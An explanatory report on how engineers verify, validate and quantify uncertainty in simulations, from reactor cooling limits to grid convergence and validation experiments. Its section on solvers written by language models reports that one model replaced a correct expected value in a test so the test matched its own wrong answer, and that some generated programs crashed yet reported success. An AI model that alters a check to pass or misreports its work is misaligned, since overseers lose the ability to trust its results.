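# Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification of simulation models

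## What do verification, validation and uncertainty quantification mean?

Engineers use verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) to judge how far they can rely on a computer simulation when making a decision. Verification checks whether the program solves its stated equations correctly. Validation compares the model with observations to find how accurately it represents the real system for a stated use. Uncertainty quantification identifies the sources of uncertainty in a simulation and calculates their effect on the result. All three matter most where a full test of the real system would cost too much or endanger people.

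The emergency cooling of a nuclear reactor is such a case. If a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its coolant, the emergency system has to get water to the core before the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, overheats. Nobody is going to test this by breaking the main pipe of a working power station, so US law accepts a calculation instead. As of July 2026, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the online text of the federal regulations (eCFR), requires the system's "calculated cooling performance" after such an accident to meet set criteria, and the calculation to use an acceptable model. The best-known criterion, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission restates in its guide for reactor operators, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance*, is that the calculated temperature of the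 hottest cladding must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,204°C).

Suppose the program calculates a temperature of 2,110°F, which is 90 degrees below the limit. That margin is reliable only if the error from solving the equations is much smaller than 90 degrees, the equations describe boiling water in a broken reactor reasonably well, and plausible changes in the inputs don't push the answer over the limit.

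Engineers call the peak cladding temperature the *quantity of interest*, the number on which the decision depends. The *context of use* is the question the model is meant to help answer and the role its result plays in the decision. Here the question is whether this cooling system is adequate, and the decision depends mainly on the calculation. In medicine a model may play a smaller role, alongside bench tests and clinical data. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* describes a standard for medical devices under which the required rigour rises with the model's influence on the decision and the harm a wrong decision could do. The *referent* is whatever the engineers compare the simulation with. For the reactor it is largely data from smaller experimental rigs, so engineers also have to work out how those data apply to a large plant.

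### From the real system to a number

The simulated reactor temperature comes from a series of models, each made from the one before. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), also known as NASA-STD-7009B, distinguishes three. The conceptual model is the collection of assumptions and descriptions that represent the real system, including what is left out and which parts affect which others. The mathematical model turns this into equations, with the boundary values, starting conditions and data they need. The computational model is the working program.

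A thrown ball is an example simple enough to follow by hand, unlike a reactor code. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which publishes many of the standards in this field, works through this example in its *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026). A launcher throws a 200-gram ball at 50 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees, and the quantity of interest is how far the ball travels.

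| Link in the chain | In the ball example | Error that enters here | Size in ASME's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real system to conceptual model | A point flies over flat ground under gravity and air drag, with no wind and no spin | Missing or mistaken physics (model-form error) | Part of a 6.35 m overprediction |
| Conceptual to mathematical model | Equations of motion with drag proportional to speed squared, plus values for air density, drag coefficient, speed and angle | Wrong formulas, uncertain inputs | 5.89 m from the inputs |
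| Mathematical model to program | The program advances the ball in steps of 0.05 seconds | Programming mistakes, numerical error | 2.78 m of numerical error |
| Program to result | 10,000 runs with varied inputs give an average of 86.61 m | Mistakes in set-up or reading, too few runs | No figure |
| Experiment, for comparison | Ten real throws average 80.26 m | Measurement error, variation between throws | 2.01 m |

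Verification checks whether the program implements the equations correctly and how accurate each solution is. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) points out that this is a purely mathematical task. Someone could in principle verify the ball program without ever seeing a ball, which is why a correct program can embody a wrong model. If there was a headwind on the day of the throws, the equations leave it out, and inspecting the code won't reveal it. Only the comparison with real throws can show that something is missing. Even then, the 6.35 m is the difference between two averages, and we can't tell from it alone which row of the table it belongs to.

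Conversely, a wrong program can agree with the data if its errors cancel. This already happens to some extent in the table. With very fine time steps, the same equations give a distance of about 88.8 m at the central values of the inputs, some 2.8 m farther than the coarse program gives. The coarse steps therefore bring the answer closer to the measured 80 m, and a programmer who improves the program makes the agreement worse. The error in the physics is nearer 9 m than 6 m.

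Now suppose a typing slip also makes the drag force 14 per cent too strong. The calculated average drops to about 80 m, almost exactly the measured value, even though the physics is wrong, the time step is too coarse and the code has a bug. At another launch speed, or with a heavier ball, there is no reason for these errors to cancel. This is the reason for a principle in ASME's first guide, which *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) quotes: "Verification must precede validation." Without verification, an engineer can't tell whether agreement with the measurement comes from a sound model or from errors that cancel.

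*Calibration* can produce the same agreement deliberately. NASA defines it as adjusting a model's parameters to improve agreement with a referent, and notes that people also call it tuning. Raising the ball's drag coefficient from 0.47 to about 0.54 has the same effect as the typing slip. This may be justified if the original value was a guess. But once the ten throws have been used to choose the coefficient, their agreement with the tuned model is no longer evidence that the model can predict. If the original mismatch was actually caused by a headwind, the tuned model will be wrong on the next calm day.

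Engineers divide the remaining uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatory uncertainty* is variation inherent in the system, such as air density that changes by 5 per cent from throw to throw. More knowledge will not remove it, but NASA notes that a change to the system, or to the way people operate it, can. Throwing the ball indoors would be such a change. *Epistemic uncertainty* is due to lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. For example, ASME takes the drag coefficient as known to within 10 per cent, and wind tunnel tests would narrow that range. Doubt about the equations themselves is also epistemic.

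The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty helps in deciding how to spend money, because it shows where another experiment would help. In the ball example, the inputs contribute more uncertainty than the time step or the measurements. The drag coefficient is the most important input, and ASME recommends determining it more precisely as the next step. However, the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the question. Air density is aleatory for someone planning a season of throws, but epistemic for someone about to make a single throw, who could check a barometer and a thermometer.

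### Valid for what?

A model is validated for a particular use, so the phrase "a validated model", which engineers often use, is strictly speaking incomplete. NASA defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses", and ASME's 2006 guide ties each validation to one model and one intended use. The same equations can be accurate enough to choose a site for a throwing range but useless for hitting a target. In the reactor, close agreement on peak temperature would not show that the program also correctly predicts hydrogen production, which the law limits too.

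The conditions under which a model is compared with data matter as much as the quantities compared. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) uses the example of a city traffic model that planners want to use when deciding on new roads. The model could closely match data from a quiet Sunday morning, but that would be little evidence that it can predict traffic at rush hour, when the roads fill up.

NASA defines a model's *domain of validation* as the region that encloses all the sets of inputs for which the model's responses compare favourably with the referent. Using the model outside this region is *extrapolation*. NASA also defines a wider region, the model's limits, beyond which the program stops working properly. Outside the domain of validation but within these limits, the program still runs and prints an answer in the usual format, but no observations support that answer.

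This domain can have a lower limit as well as an upper one, so a model or a material that has passed a harsh test is not necessarily safe under milder conditions. The heat shield of NASA's Orion spacecraft is an example, although the evidence there came mainly from physical tests. Orion returned from its first, uncrewed trip around the Moon, Artemis I, by dipping into the atmosphere, skipping out and entering again. Charred material unexpectedly broke off the shield in several places. NASA explains that engineers had tested the skip on the ground, but at much higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. In those tests, the high heating let a porous char form, and gas inside the material escaped through it. The heating in flight was below the tested range, which slowed the formation of char while gas went on accumulating, until the pressure cracked the shield.

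After engineers reproduced the cracking in the laboratory and learned what caused it, NASA kept the same shield for Artemis II, which carried four astronauts, and changed the way the capsule entered the atmosphere. In the vocabulary of this field, the engineers changed the use but not the object. NASA (2026) reports that the shield performed as expected.

The standards differ somewhat on how close the agreement has to be. Under ASME's standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, validation estimates the model's error and has no pass mark (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022). The person making the decision judges whether an error of 6 m is tolerable. NASA's domain of validation does include a pass mark, since somebody has to decide what counts as comparing "favourably", and NASA accordingly wants a project to record its acceptance criteria. The difference is smaller than it looks, because both approaches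 require a measurement and then a judgement that depends on how the model will be used.

A sharper disagreement concerns the referent. NASA allows it to be the real system, a similar system, or a more detailed simulation. William Oberkampf, a consultant and the co-author of a standard textbook, is stricter. He says in an interview, NAFEMS's *Model calibration and model validation*, that validation needs experimental data and that comparing one code with another doesn't count. His rule is safer because two simulations can agree while sharing a mistaken assumption. NASA's wider definition is useful for things that nobody can measure yet, provided the engineers ask what the more detailed simulation was itself compared with.

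### The same words in systems engineering

Software and systems engineers also use "verification" and "validation", but with different meanings. *Validation and Verification Terminology* (Muller, 2025) gives the usual definitions, in which verification checks whether the builders made what they had specified and validation checks whether the system fits the users' needs. An engineer who puts a pump from the emergency cooling system on a test stand and measures whether it delivers the specified flow is *verifying* the pump in this sense, although this involves measuring a real object, whereas a modeller who compares a simulated pump with measurements from the same stand is *validating* the model.

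A simulation is a piece of software, so both vocabularies can apply to it. NASA's definition of verification mixes the two, referring to compliance with "requirements and specifications" as set out in the conceptual model, the mathematical model "or other constructs". ASME's course refers only to the accuracy of a numerical solution. NASA's looser wording has the advantage of also covering simulations that run on rules instead of equations. Working groups from three engineering societies have agreed to draw up a "Rosetta Stone" that maps one community's terms onto another's. William Schindel presents the project in *A Cross-Society Collaboration Project, Mapping Consistency Confirmation Frameworks of Different Communities*. In this report, "verification" and "validation" always have the modeller's meaning.

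### How the standards arose

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a guide to the verification and validation of fluid-dynamics simulations in 1998. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025), which is about models learned from data, still cites it. ASME formed a committee in 2001 and published its first guide, for solid mechanics, in 2006, according to *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023), a Machine Design article by two ASME staff members.

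NASA developed its standard for models and simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. An internal report after the accident called for action on the subject, and the agency issued an interim standard in December 2006 and the full one in July 2008. The foreword still cites the accident board's findings. The March 2024 edition contains 43 requirements, many of which oblige a project to record details such as the model's intended use, assumptions, domain of validation and known defects.

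ASME has meanwhile added to its single guide and now lists documents on solid mechanics, fluid flow and heat transfer, scaling up from nuclear test rigs, medical devices, the life cycle of a model and choosing simulation software. The committee added "uncertainty quantification" to its name in 2021. Its many subcommittees had begun to use terms differently, so at the end of 2022 ASME issued a common glossary, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022), also known as VVUQ 1-2022. Its stated purpose is to help people who build and use models communicate the evidence that justifies applying a model "for the context of use". The next edition is due in 2027.

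## How do engineers check that a program solves its equations correctly?

The ball program in the previous section could contain a typing mistake, and its time steps could also be too coarse. Engineers use *code verification* to find mistakes in the program, and *solution verification* to estimate the numerical error in a particular run, such as the 2.78 m in ASME's example. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, explains that engineers do code verification more or less once for each set of program options, but repeat solution verification for every run that differs much from earlier ones. Code verification comes first because an error estimate is of little use if the program has a bug in its equations.

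Programmers catch some errors by using tools to scan the source code for undefined variables, and by rerunning old cases after each change to see whether the answers have moved. Neither step would find a drag term that had been 14 per cent too strong from the start. To find that kind of error, engineers need a problem with a known answer. Roy ranks the tests by rigour. The weakest is to ask an expert whether the output looks right. A better test measures the error against a known answer, and a still better one checks that the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. The strictest test checks that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. This test is the hardest to pass and therefore the most sensitive to mistakes.

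### Manufactured solutions

Few equations of practical interest have exact solutions, and the solutions that exist are often too simple to test much. For example, in the flow between a fixed plate and a parallel moving plate, the velocity rises linearly from the fixed plate to the moving one. Its second derivative is zero, so the viscous term vanishes, and a bug in that term would not affect the result.

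In the *method of manufactured solutions*, which Roy traces to Patrick Roache and Stanly Steinberg in 1984, the engineer chooses a solution first and then derives a problem that has this solution. An engineer could apply the method to the equation −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1, which gives the temperature u along a rod with a heat source f and both ends held at zero.

1. Choose a solution. Here it is u = sin(πx), which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle.
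2. Derive the source term. Differentiating twice gives u″ = −π² sin(πx), so the source has to be f = π² sin(πx). No real rod needs to have such a source, because the test concerns only the mathematics.
3. Run the program on finer and finer grids. It calculates u only at points a distance h apart, and replaces the second derivative with a central difference, (u₍ᵢ₋₁₎ − 2uᵢ + u₍ᵢ₊₁₎)/h².
4. Compare the rate at which the error falls with the theoretical rate. A Taylor expansion shows that the central difference equals u″ plus an error whose largest part is h²/12 times the fourth derivative. The error should therefore be proportional to h². This exponent is the *order of accuracy*, and an order of 2 means that halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter.

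If E is the error and the spacing shrinks by a factor r, the observed order is p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln r. At the midpoint of the rod the results are:

| Spacing | Calculated value (exact: 1) | Error | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.05303 | 0.05303 | – |
| 1/8 | 1.01295 | 0.01295 | 2.03 |
| 1/16 | 1.00322 | 0.00322 | 2.01 |

The observed order approaches 2, as the theory predicts. For this solution, the theory also predicts an error of π²h²/12, which is 0.00321 on the finest grid.

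An engineer who measures the error at only one point can miss a bug. Suppose the program has an indexing slip and reads the heat source one grid point too far to the right. The midpoint values become 0.745, 0.936 and 0.984. These are much less accurate than before, but their errors still fall by a factor of four each time, because the rod is symmetrical and the part of the error that falls more slowly is zero in the middle. A quarter of the way along the rod, the errors for spacings of 1/32, 1/64 and 1/128 are 0.0175, 0.0095 and 0.0049. They only roughly halve each time, so the order there is 1, which reveals the bug. Roy therefore calculates both the largest error and the root-mean-square error over the whole grid.

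Roy also recommends choosing a smooth solution with no vanishing derivatives, and keeping the terms of the equations similar in size so that a large correct term doesn't mask an error in a small one. In Roy's main example, two aerospace programs solve the equations of a frictionless gas on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Both show about second-order accuracy, although the order of one seems to level off slightly above 2, and a finer grid would be needed to be sure. The source terms for such equations run to many lines, so engineers use a computer to do the algebra.

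The method also works for programs that simulate very different things from heated rods. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) applies it to a toolkit for simulating plasmas. But engineers must be able to add the extra source terms to the code, which rules out many commercial programs, and they need a new derivation for every option that changes the equations. A passing result applies only to what was tested. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports an observed order of 1.99 for its reference solver and notes that this verifies the discretisation but not the conditions under which the solver later runs.

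### How large is the error in this run?

In a real design problem nobody knows the exact answer, so engineers estimate the error from the calculated values alone. We can do the same with the three values in the table by pretending not to know that the exact answer is 1. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the values from the finest grid to the coarsest, we can calculate the observed order from the differences between them: p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r = ln(0.04008/0.00973) / ln 2 = 2.04.

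With second-order accuracy, the error on the middle grid is about four times the error on the fine grid, so the difference between the two values, 0.00973, is about three times the fine-grid error. That error is therefore about 0.00324. Subtracting it from the fine-grid value of 1.00322 gives 0.99998, which is much closer to the true value than any of the three runs. This method is called *Richardson extrapolation* after Lewis Fry Richardson, who used it in 1910 to calculate by hand the stresses in a masonry dam.

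The extrapolated value could be too high or too low, so Roache added a safety margin. The *grid convergence index* (GCI), which Roache proposed in 1994 in *Perspective*, gives a band around the fine-grid result:

GCI = F / (rᵖ − 1) × |f₂ − f₁| / |f₁|

F is the safety factor. With F = 1.25 and p = 2, the index is 1.25/3 × 0.00973/1.00322, or about 0.40 per cent. The true error, 0.32 per cent, lies within the band. Roache recommends a factor of 1.25 only for studies with at least three grids in which the observed order matches the theoretical one, and a factor of 3 when there are only two grids and the engineer has to assume the order. Roy reports that 1.25 worked well in two studies of fluid-flow problems, one with at least sixteen grids per case. He adds that experts still disagreed about which factor would give 95 per cent confidence.

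Dividing by rᵖ − 1 corrects the common mistake of reporting the difference between the solutions on two grids as the error. In Roy's example, the two solutions differ by 5 per cent. The estimated error is 0.71 per cent if the method is third-order and the spacing was halved, but 9.1 per cent if the method is first-order and the spacing shrank by a factor of only 1.5.

These checks work only if two other numerical errors are small. One comes from rounding numbers, and the other arises because many programs solve their equations by repeated approximation and stop before reaching the exact solution. Roy recommends keeping both at least a hundred times smaller than the error due to the grid. A small change from one iteration to the next is poor evidence that the approximation error is small, because the program may have stalled. A better test is to substitute the current answer into the discretised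 equations and measure the difference between their two sides.

The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial hosted by NASA, works through a more realistic case, the pressure recovery of a supersonic engine inlet. Three grids give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order is 1.79, compared with a theoretical 2, and the GCI is 0.10 per cent. The tutorial then tests whether the grids are fine enough for the theory to hold. If they are, the GCIs of the two pairs of grids should differ by a factor of rᵖ. Their ratio divided by rᵖ is 1.002, close to the expected 1, and the tutorial concludes that the solutions are well within the required range.

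However, any three grids with similar answers would pass this last check. The order p was fitted to the same three values, so when it is substituted into the ratio, everything cancels except f₁/f₂, which is 0.97050/0.96854 = 1.002. Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one is a real check, and so is running a fourth grid.

### Converging to the wrong answer

A grid study only compares a program's results on different grids with each other. Suppose the rod program halves the heat source by mistake. All three midpoint values are half as large, but the observed order is still 2.04 and the GCI is still 0.40 per cent, even though the answer is wrong by 50 per cent. A manufactured solution would expose the bug, because the error would stay near one half however fine the grid.

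*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) shows that this happens with realistic bugs. The test program calculates the electrical impedance of a catheter electrode pressed against heart muscle. The impedance is 93.95 ohms. Dovelos put five one-line bugs into a correct program and ran each version on three grids.

| Bug | Calculated impedance (correct: 93.95 ohms) |
|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 |
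| Only the bottom face of the electrode carries the voltage | 390.9 |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 |
| Weighting for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 |

All five versions converged smoothly, so they would have passed a grid study. Checking the order of magnitude would have caught only the fourth. The first is the most worrying, because its error of 0.2 per cent is small enough to be mistaken for ordinary numerical error.

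Dovelos proposes that the solver return two fields along with the impedance: a voltage field that matches the specified boundary values and a current field that conserves charge exactly. The voltage field's energy gives a lower bound on the true impedance, and the current field's energy gives an upper bound. A small separate program checks the fields against the written specification and calculates the bounds, including rounding error. It caught all five bugs without being given the right answer. So far the method covers one steady, linear problem, and the bounds apply only to the stated equations. Validation must test whether those equations describe heart tissue, and numerical error is one of several uncertainties in that test.

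### Coarse grids, shocks and chaos

Everything above assumes that the grid is fine enough for the leading error term to dominate. Roy warns that on coarser grids the error estimate may behave randomly, and no safety factor is sure to be large enough. Many engineering simulations use grids this coarse. Lockard (2010), at NASA, reports that in flow problems the relative error may have to be as small as 0.1 per cent before the expected order appears, and that most flow simulations already use about the finest grid their computing resources allow. Halving the grid spacing and time step in a three-dimensional simulation multiplies the computation by 16, so the last run in a three-grid study needs 256 times as much computation as the first.

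Sharp corners also cause problems. For the catheter electrode, Dovelos used a standard simulation package and a grid that was not refined at the electrode's edges, and found smooth convergence but an observed order of only 1.09. The GCI band with a factor of 1.25 ran from 93.5687 to 93.9499 ohms and just missed the true value, which a factor of 3 would have covered. The NPARC tutorial recommends 1.25 whenever there are three grids, without Roache's condition about the order, so an engineer who followed it here would have used too small a factor.

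At a shock wave, pressure and density jump almost instantly, and the Taylor expansion behind the theory breaks down. Roy cites work suggesting that simulations of frictionless flow with shocks fall to first order on fine grids, whatever the formal order of the method. An engineer who halves the spacing and still assumes second order will divide the difference between grids by 3 instead of 1, underestimating the error threefold. The NPARC Alliance accepts that extrapolation is invalid near a shock but still considers it usable for totals over the whole flow, such as drag. Manufactured solutions don't help with shocks either, because they have to be smooth. When Roy wrote, researchers were still studying how to manufacture a solution that contains a shock.

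Chaotic flows pose a different problem because tiny errors grow exponentially. If errors double every second, halving the grid spacing of a second-order program cuts the initial error to a quarter, so the error takes two seconds longer to reach any given size. At late times, the value at a given point and moment therefore keeps changing however much engineers refine the grid. They compare averages over time instead, but an average from a finite run has a sampling error, which shrinks only with the square root of the run's length. To detect a grid error four times smaller, they need a run about sixteen times as long. The code itself is easier to check because engineers can use a smooth manufactured solution and a short test.

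### Writing the program again

Many simulations consist of rules instead of equations. In an agent-based model, for example, simulated people or firms follow rules and the program records what happens. Such a model has no exact solution that its results should approach as a grid is refined, so it has no order of accuracy to check. The main substitute is to have someone else write the program again from the same description and compare the results.

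*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes two large studies of scientific software from the early 1990s. In the first, automatic tools searched the source text of 55 Fortran packages and 68 C packages in regular use, over five million lines in all, for misuse of the programming language. The C packages did better than the Fortran packages, which had about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines and inconsistencies in one in seven calls between parts of a program.

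A count of faults gives little indication of how wrong a program's answers are, and Hatton complains in a later paper, *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, that researchers have put far more effort into counting faults than into measuring the errors in the answers. The second experiment examined the answers directly, using programs from the oil industry. Oil companies look for deposits by recording echoes from underground and processing them in about 30 steps. They had kept their programs secret from one another, so several companies had independently programmed the same published algorithms. Hatton and Andy Roberts gave the same data to nine of these packages, specified every setting in a 46-page document, and compared the results after each of 14 standard steps.

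At the start the packages agreed to about 0.001 per cent, or six significant figures. By the stage where geologists begin to interpret the data, the spread had reached about 100 per cent, and the packages agreed to only one figure, when geologists needed two or three. The nine pictures differed enough to change conclusions about where the oil was, and Hatton notes that a well drilled in the wrong place could cost 20 million dollars. According to the original report's abstract, reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), disagreement grew by about 1 per cent for every 4,000 lines of code.

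There is good evidence that bugs caused much of the disagreement. An earlier test of one package on different computers and compilers had given agreement to four figures, so hardware explains little of it. Many results were shifted by one or two samples, the classic sign of an indexing slip like the one in the rod program. And each time Hatton and Roberts took a discrepancy back to the developers, they found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. The disagreement alone would not have proved error, because nobody knew the correct picture, seismic data are noisy, and some of the processing can amplify small differences. The software is now more than thirty years old, so the rates may not apply today, but the kinds of mistake probably still do.

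In a more recent and more successful comparison, Diskin, Thomas, Rumsey and colleagues (2015) ran three widely used flow codes, two from NASA and one from the German Aerospace Center, on the same aerofoil and flat plate. All three appear to converge to the same limit as the grid is refined, but at different rates, so a comparison on a single grid would have shown differences that were not caused by bugs.

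Hatton recommends checking any important computational result with at least one independent implementation, but concedes that independently written programs can contain the same errors. Roy is more sceptical, because new programs often borrow algorithms from old ones and agreement with an unverified program verifies nothing. The two views are compatible if re-implementation is one check among several. For instance, *FrFNO* (2026) reports that a separately written solver agreed with the main one to about 14 decimal places, and also uses manufactured solutions. Such close agreement makes an error in only one program very unlikely, and the manufactured solutions guard against errors common to both.

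Rule-based models have no second safeguard, so the quality of the description matters more. Suppose ten people stand in a row, the leftmost is infected, and the rule is "a person with an infected neighbour becomes infected". If the program updates everyone at once, the infection advances by one person per step. If it updates them one at a time from left to right, all ten are infected after the first step. Both programs follow the rule as written. In Hatton's experiment, too, the packages disagreed two to seven times more on steps that had no complete published specification.

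Modellers created the ODD protocol as a template for describing agent-based models fully enough for someone else to rebuild them and reproduce the results. *ODD+LLM* (2026) argues that the protocol needs extending for simulations in which a large language model determines each agent's actions, because the template has no place to record what text the model receives or how its reply is turned into an action. It reviews 28 such simulations to find where someone rebuilding them would have to guess.

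### Programs written by language models

Language models now write solvers as well, often for people who never read the code. The usual test, whether the program runs, is a poor one. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three language models write input files for 220 benchmark cases in MOOSE, a package for simulating several physical processes together. Depending on the model, 41 to 60 per cent of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested.

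Convergence does not show that a program is correct either. Dovelos also obtained three programs for the catheter problem from language models. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct one in 88 lines. The open model Qwen 3.8 wrote the other two. One crashed but still reported success to the operating system. The other, 814 lines long, never passed the electrode's voltage into the equations. Its impedance was too small by a factor of about 1.5 million, yet it converged smoothly as the grid got finer. A manufactured solution with non-zero boundary values would have exposed the mistake. Three programs are too few to say how often this happens.

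Several research groups have built such tests into their benchmarks. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) grades some solvers against manufactured solutions that the model cannot see. One solver passed with a relative error of 6.5 × 10⁻⁹, far below the limit of 10⁻⁶. This test measures error on only one grid, however, and is easier to pass than a test of order of accuracy. *CodePDE* (2025) does test convergence, and found that GPT-4o mini failed only 8.6 per cent of the time because it mostly chose simple first-order methods. Most of the solvers generated in *PDE-SHARP* (2025) were also first-order. A first-order solver may be correct, but it needs a much finer grid to match the accuracy of a higher-order one. Verification also matters for training data, since models learn from existing code. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) uses grid refinement and manufactured solutions to audit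 the solvers it collected as training examples.

The next step is to have a language model do the verification. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own manufactured solutions, derives the source terms and runs the convergence study. This removes much of the tedium that Roy complained of, but if the agent misinterprets the problem, its test may contain the same error.

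Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, measured how often that occurs. They gave 15 models 17 demanding tasks in structural mechanics, five times each. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of programs correct at the first attempt, 87.1 per cent, but only 49.9 per cent of the tests it wrote accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of tests that did both, 82.6 per cent. The ability to write solvers seems partly separate from the ability to check them.

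Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code before submitting it, and examined the 249 finished submissions that were still wrong. In 73.1 per cent of them, the model had tested too few situations, for example by trying a solver for deformable solids only on a perfect cube. In 28.5 per cent, the test and the program shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In 12 per cent, the model had explained away a discrepancy or changed the test to fit. Kimi K3, for instance, replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that reproduced its own wrong answer. Other language models sorted the submissions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

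In a remedy similar to Hatton's, one AI model wrote the program and a second, which could run it but not read its source, wrote tests from the original specification and decided when to accept it. In one task, the first version of the program matched an exact solution to about 11 decimal places. The tester then shifted the whole boundary sideways, which should move every point by the same amount, but an interior point moved incorrectly. The cause was a wrong derivative that the simpler test had not exposed.

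When Astra wrote the programs and Fable tested them, the estimated chance that three attempts in a row would all be correct was 88.8 per cent. The chance was 68.8 per cent for Astra and 79.4 per cent for Fable when each wrote programs alone in a single pass. Some of the gain probably comes from being able to run and revise the code. Hamdi and colleagues didn't test either model working alone with that ability, so it is uncertain how much the independent tester contributed.

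## What does agreement with an experiment show?

Once engineers know how accurately a program solves its equations, they can test the equations themselves against measurements, but what they learn depends heavily on the experiment.

### Experiments designed to test a model

A *validation experiment* tests how well a model predicts, whereas most experiments investigate nature or a product. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, recommend that experimenters and modellers plan it together, using trial simulations. The experimenters should measure every input the simulation needs, including initial and boundary conditions, and estimate the random and systematic errors in every measurement. They should give the modellers the inputs but withhold the results until the predictions are in, because modellers who already know the results may unintentionally keep adjusting doubtful inputs until the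 predictions look right.

A test by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) shows the effort involved. NREL had run a 10-metre research wind turbine outdoors for more than ten years. Simms, Schreck and colleagues (2001) report in *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* that the wind changed so quickly that the turbine never ran in steady conditions, so nobody could match a particular force on the blade to a particular wind. In 2000 NREL moved the turbine into the world's largest wind tunnel, at NASA's Ames Research Center, where the air speed stayed within 0.25 per cent of the chosen value. An automatic system recalibrated the 155 pressure sensors on the blades every half hour, NASA checked the pressures with separate instruments, and measurements taken a week apart were almost identical.

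NREL then invited modellers to predict the results for 20 of the more than 1,700 conditions it had tested. It gave them the wind speed, air density, rotor speed and blade angle for each case, and asked for predictions ranging from the torque on the shaft to the forces at five points along the blade (NREL, 2000).

### From single parts to the whole system

Engineers usually arrange validation experiments in a hierarchy. Single-effect tests at the bottom each isolate one process, such as heat passing from hot metal to steam. Tests higher up combine several processes in a component, and tests at the top use the complete system. Easterling, in *Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Models*, recommends designing all the experiments as one suite and measuring how well the model predicts each one before inferring anything about the real application. For a wind turbine, the hierarchy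 runs from a piece of blade in a small wind tunnel to a complete rotor in a large one, then to a turbine outdoors.

Data become scarcer and less precise towards the top of the hierarchy. A small test is cheap, so experimenters can repeat it many times and control nearly everything. A test of the complete system costs far more and may destroy it. The complete system also has more conditions to measure and more places sensors can't reach, and two systems built from the same drawings will differ slightly. For a reactor accident, the top level may have no data at all. Medicine has a similar problem. Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, note that many published models of patients on ventilators have been compared with data only for subsystems or narrow clinical scenarios. They list the limited evidence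 from living patients as one weakness of their own model.

A model that predicts each part of a system well may still predict the whole system badly, because the parts interact. Testing the complete system can't replace testing the parts, because errors in the parts may cancel. In NREL's comparison, some models predicted too much force on the inner part of the blade and too little on the outer part, but the errors happened to cancel and the total was about right. An engineer who designed a blade from those forces would have put material in the wrong places. This is why Roy and Oberkampf want experimenters to measure local values as well as totals.

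A validation experiment should also depend on the same physics as the prediction. Suppose the aim is to predict the flight of a light plastic ball. Dropping a steel ball from one metre would be a poor test, because air drag hardly affects its fall and almost any drag formula would match the result. In *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest*, Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest (2023) calculate how strongly each parameter influences the prediction and each possible experiment, then choose the experiment whose pattern of influences is most similar to the prediction's.

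### Estimating the error of the model

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, provides a way of estimating model error from a single comparison. The *comparison error* E is the simulated value S minus the measured value D. The instructions for the Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008), a meeting of fluid-dynamics modellers in Lisbon, break it down into four parts:

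E = S − D = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

The last three terms are the numerical error, the error due to wrong input values and the measurement error. The engineer knows E but none of the four errors. However, it is possible to estimate how large the last three are likely to be. If they are independent, their uncertainties combine into the *validation uncertainty*:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

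Suppose S is 105, D is 100, and the numerical, input and data uncertainties are 1, 3 and 2. Then E is 5 and u_val is √(1 + 9 + 4), or about 3.7. This value is less than 6, the sum of the three uncertainties, because independent errors are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction.

The best estimate is that the model's result is 5 too high. If the three uncertainties are standard deviations and the errors follow a normal distribution, the model error has a 95 per cent chance of lying within 2 × u_val of this estimate, between −2.5 and 12.5. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the model is wrong, but an error of 12 is as compatible with the data as an error of −2. If the uncertainties were stated at the 95 per cent level, as in the Lisbon workshop, the interval would be 1.3 to 8.7, and the model's result would almost certainly be too high. An uncertainty reported without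 its confidence level is therefore of little use.

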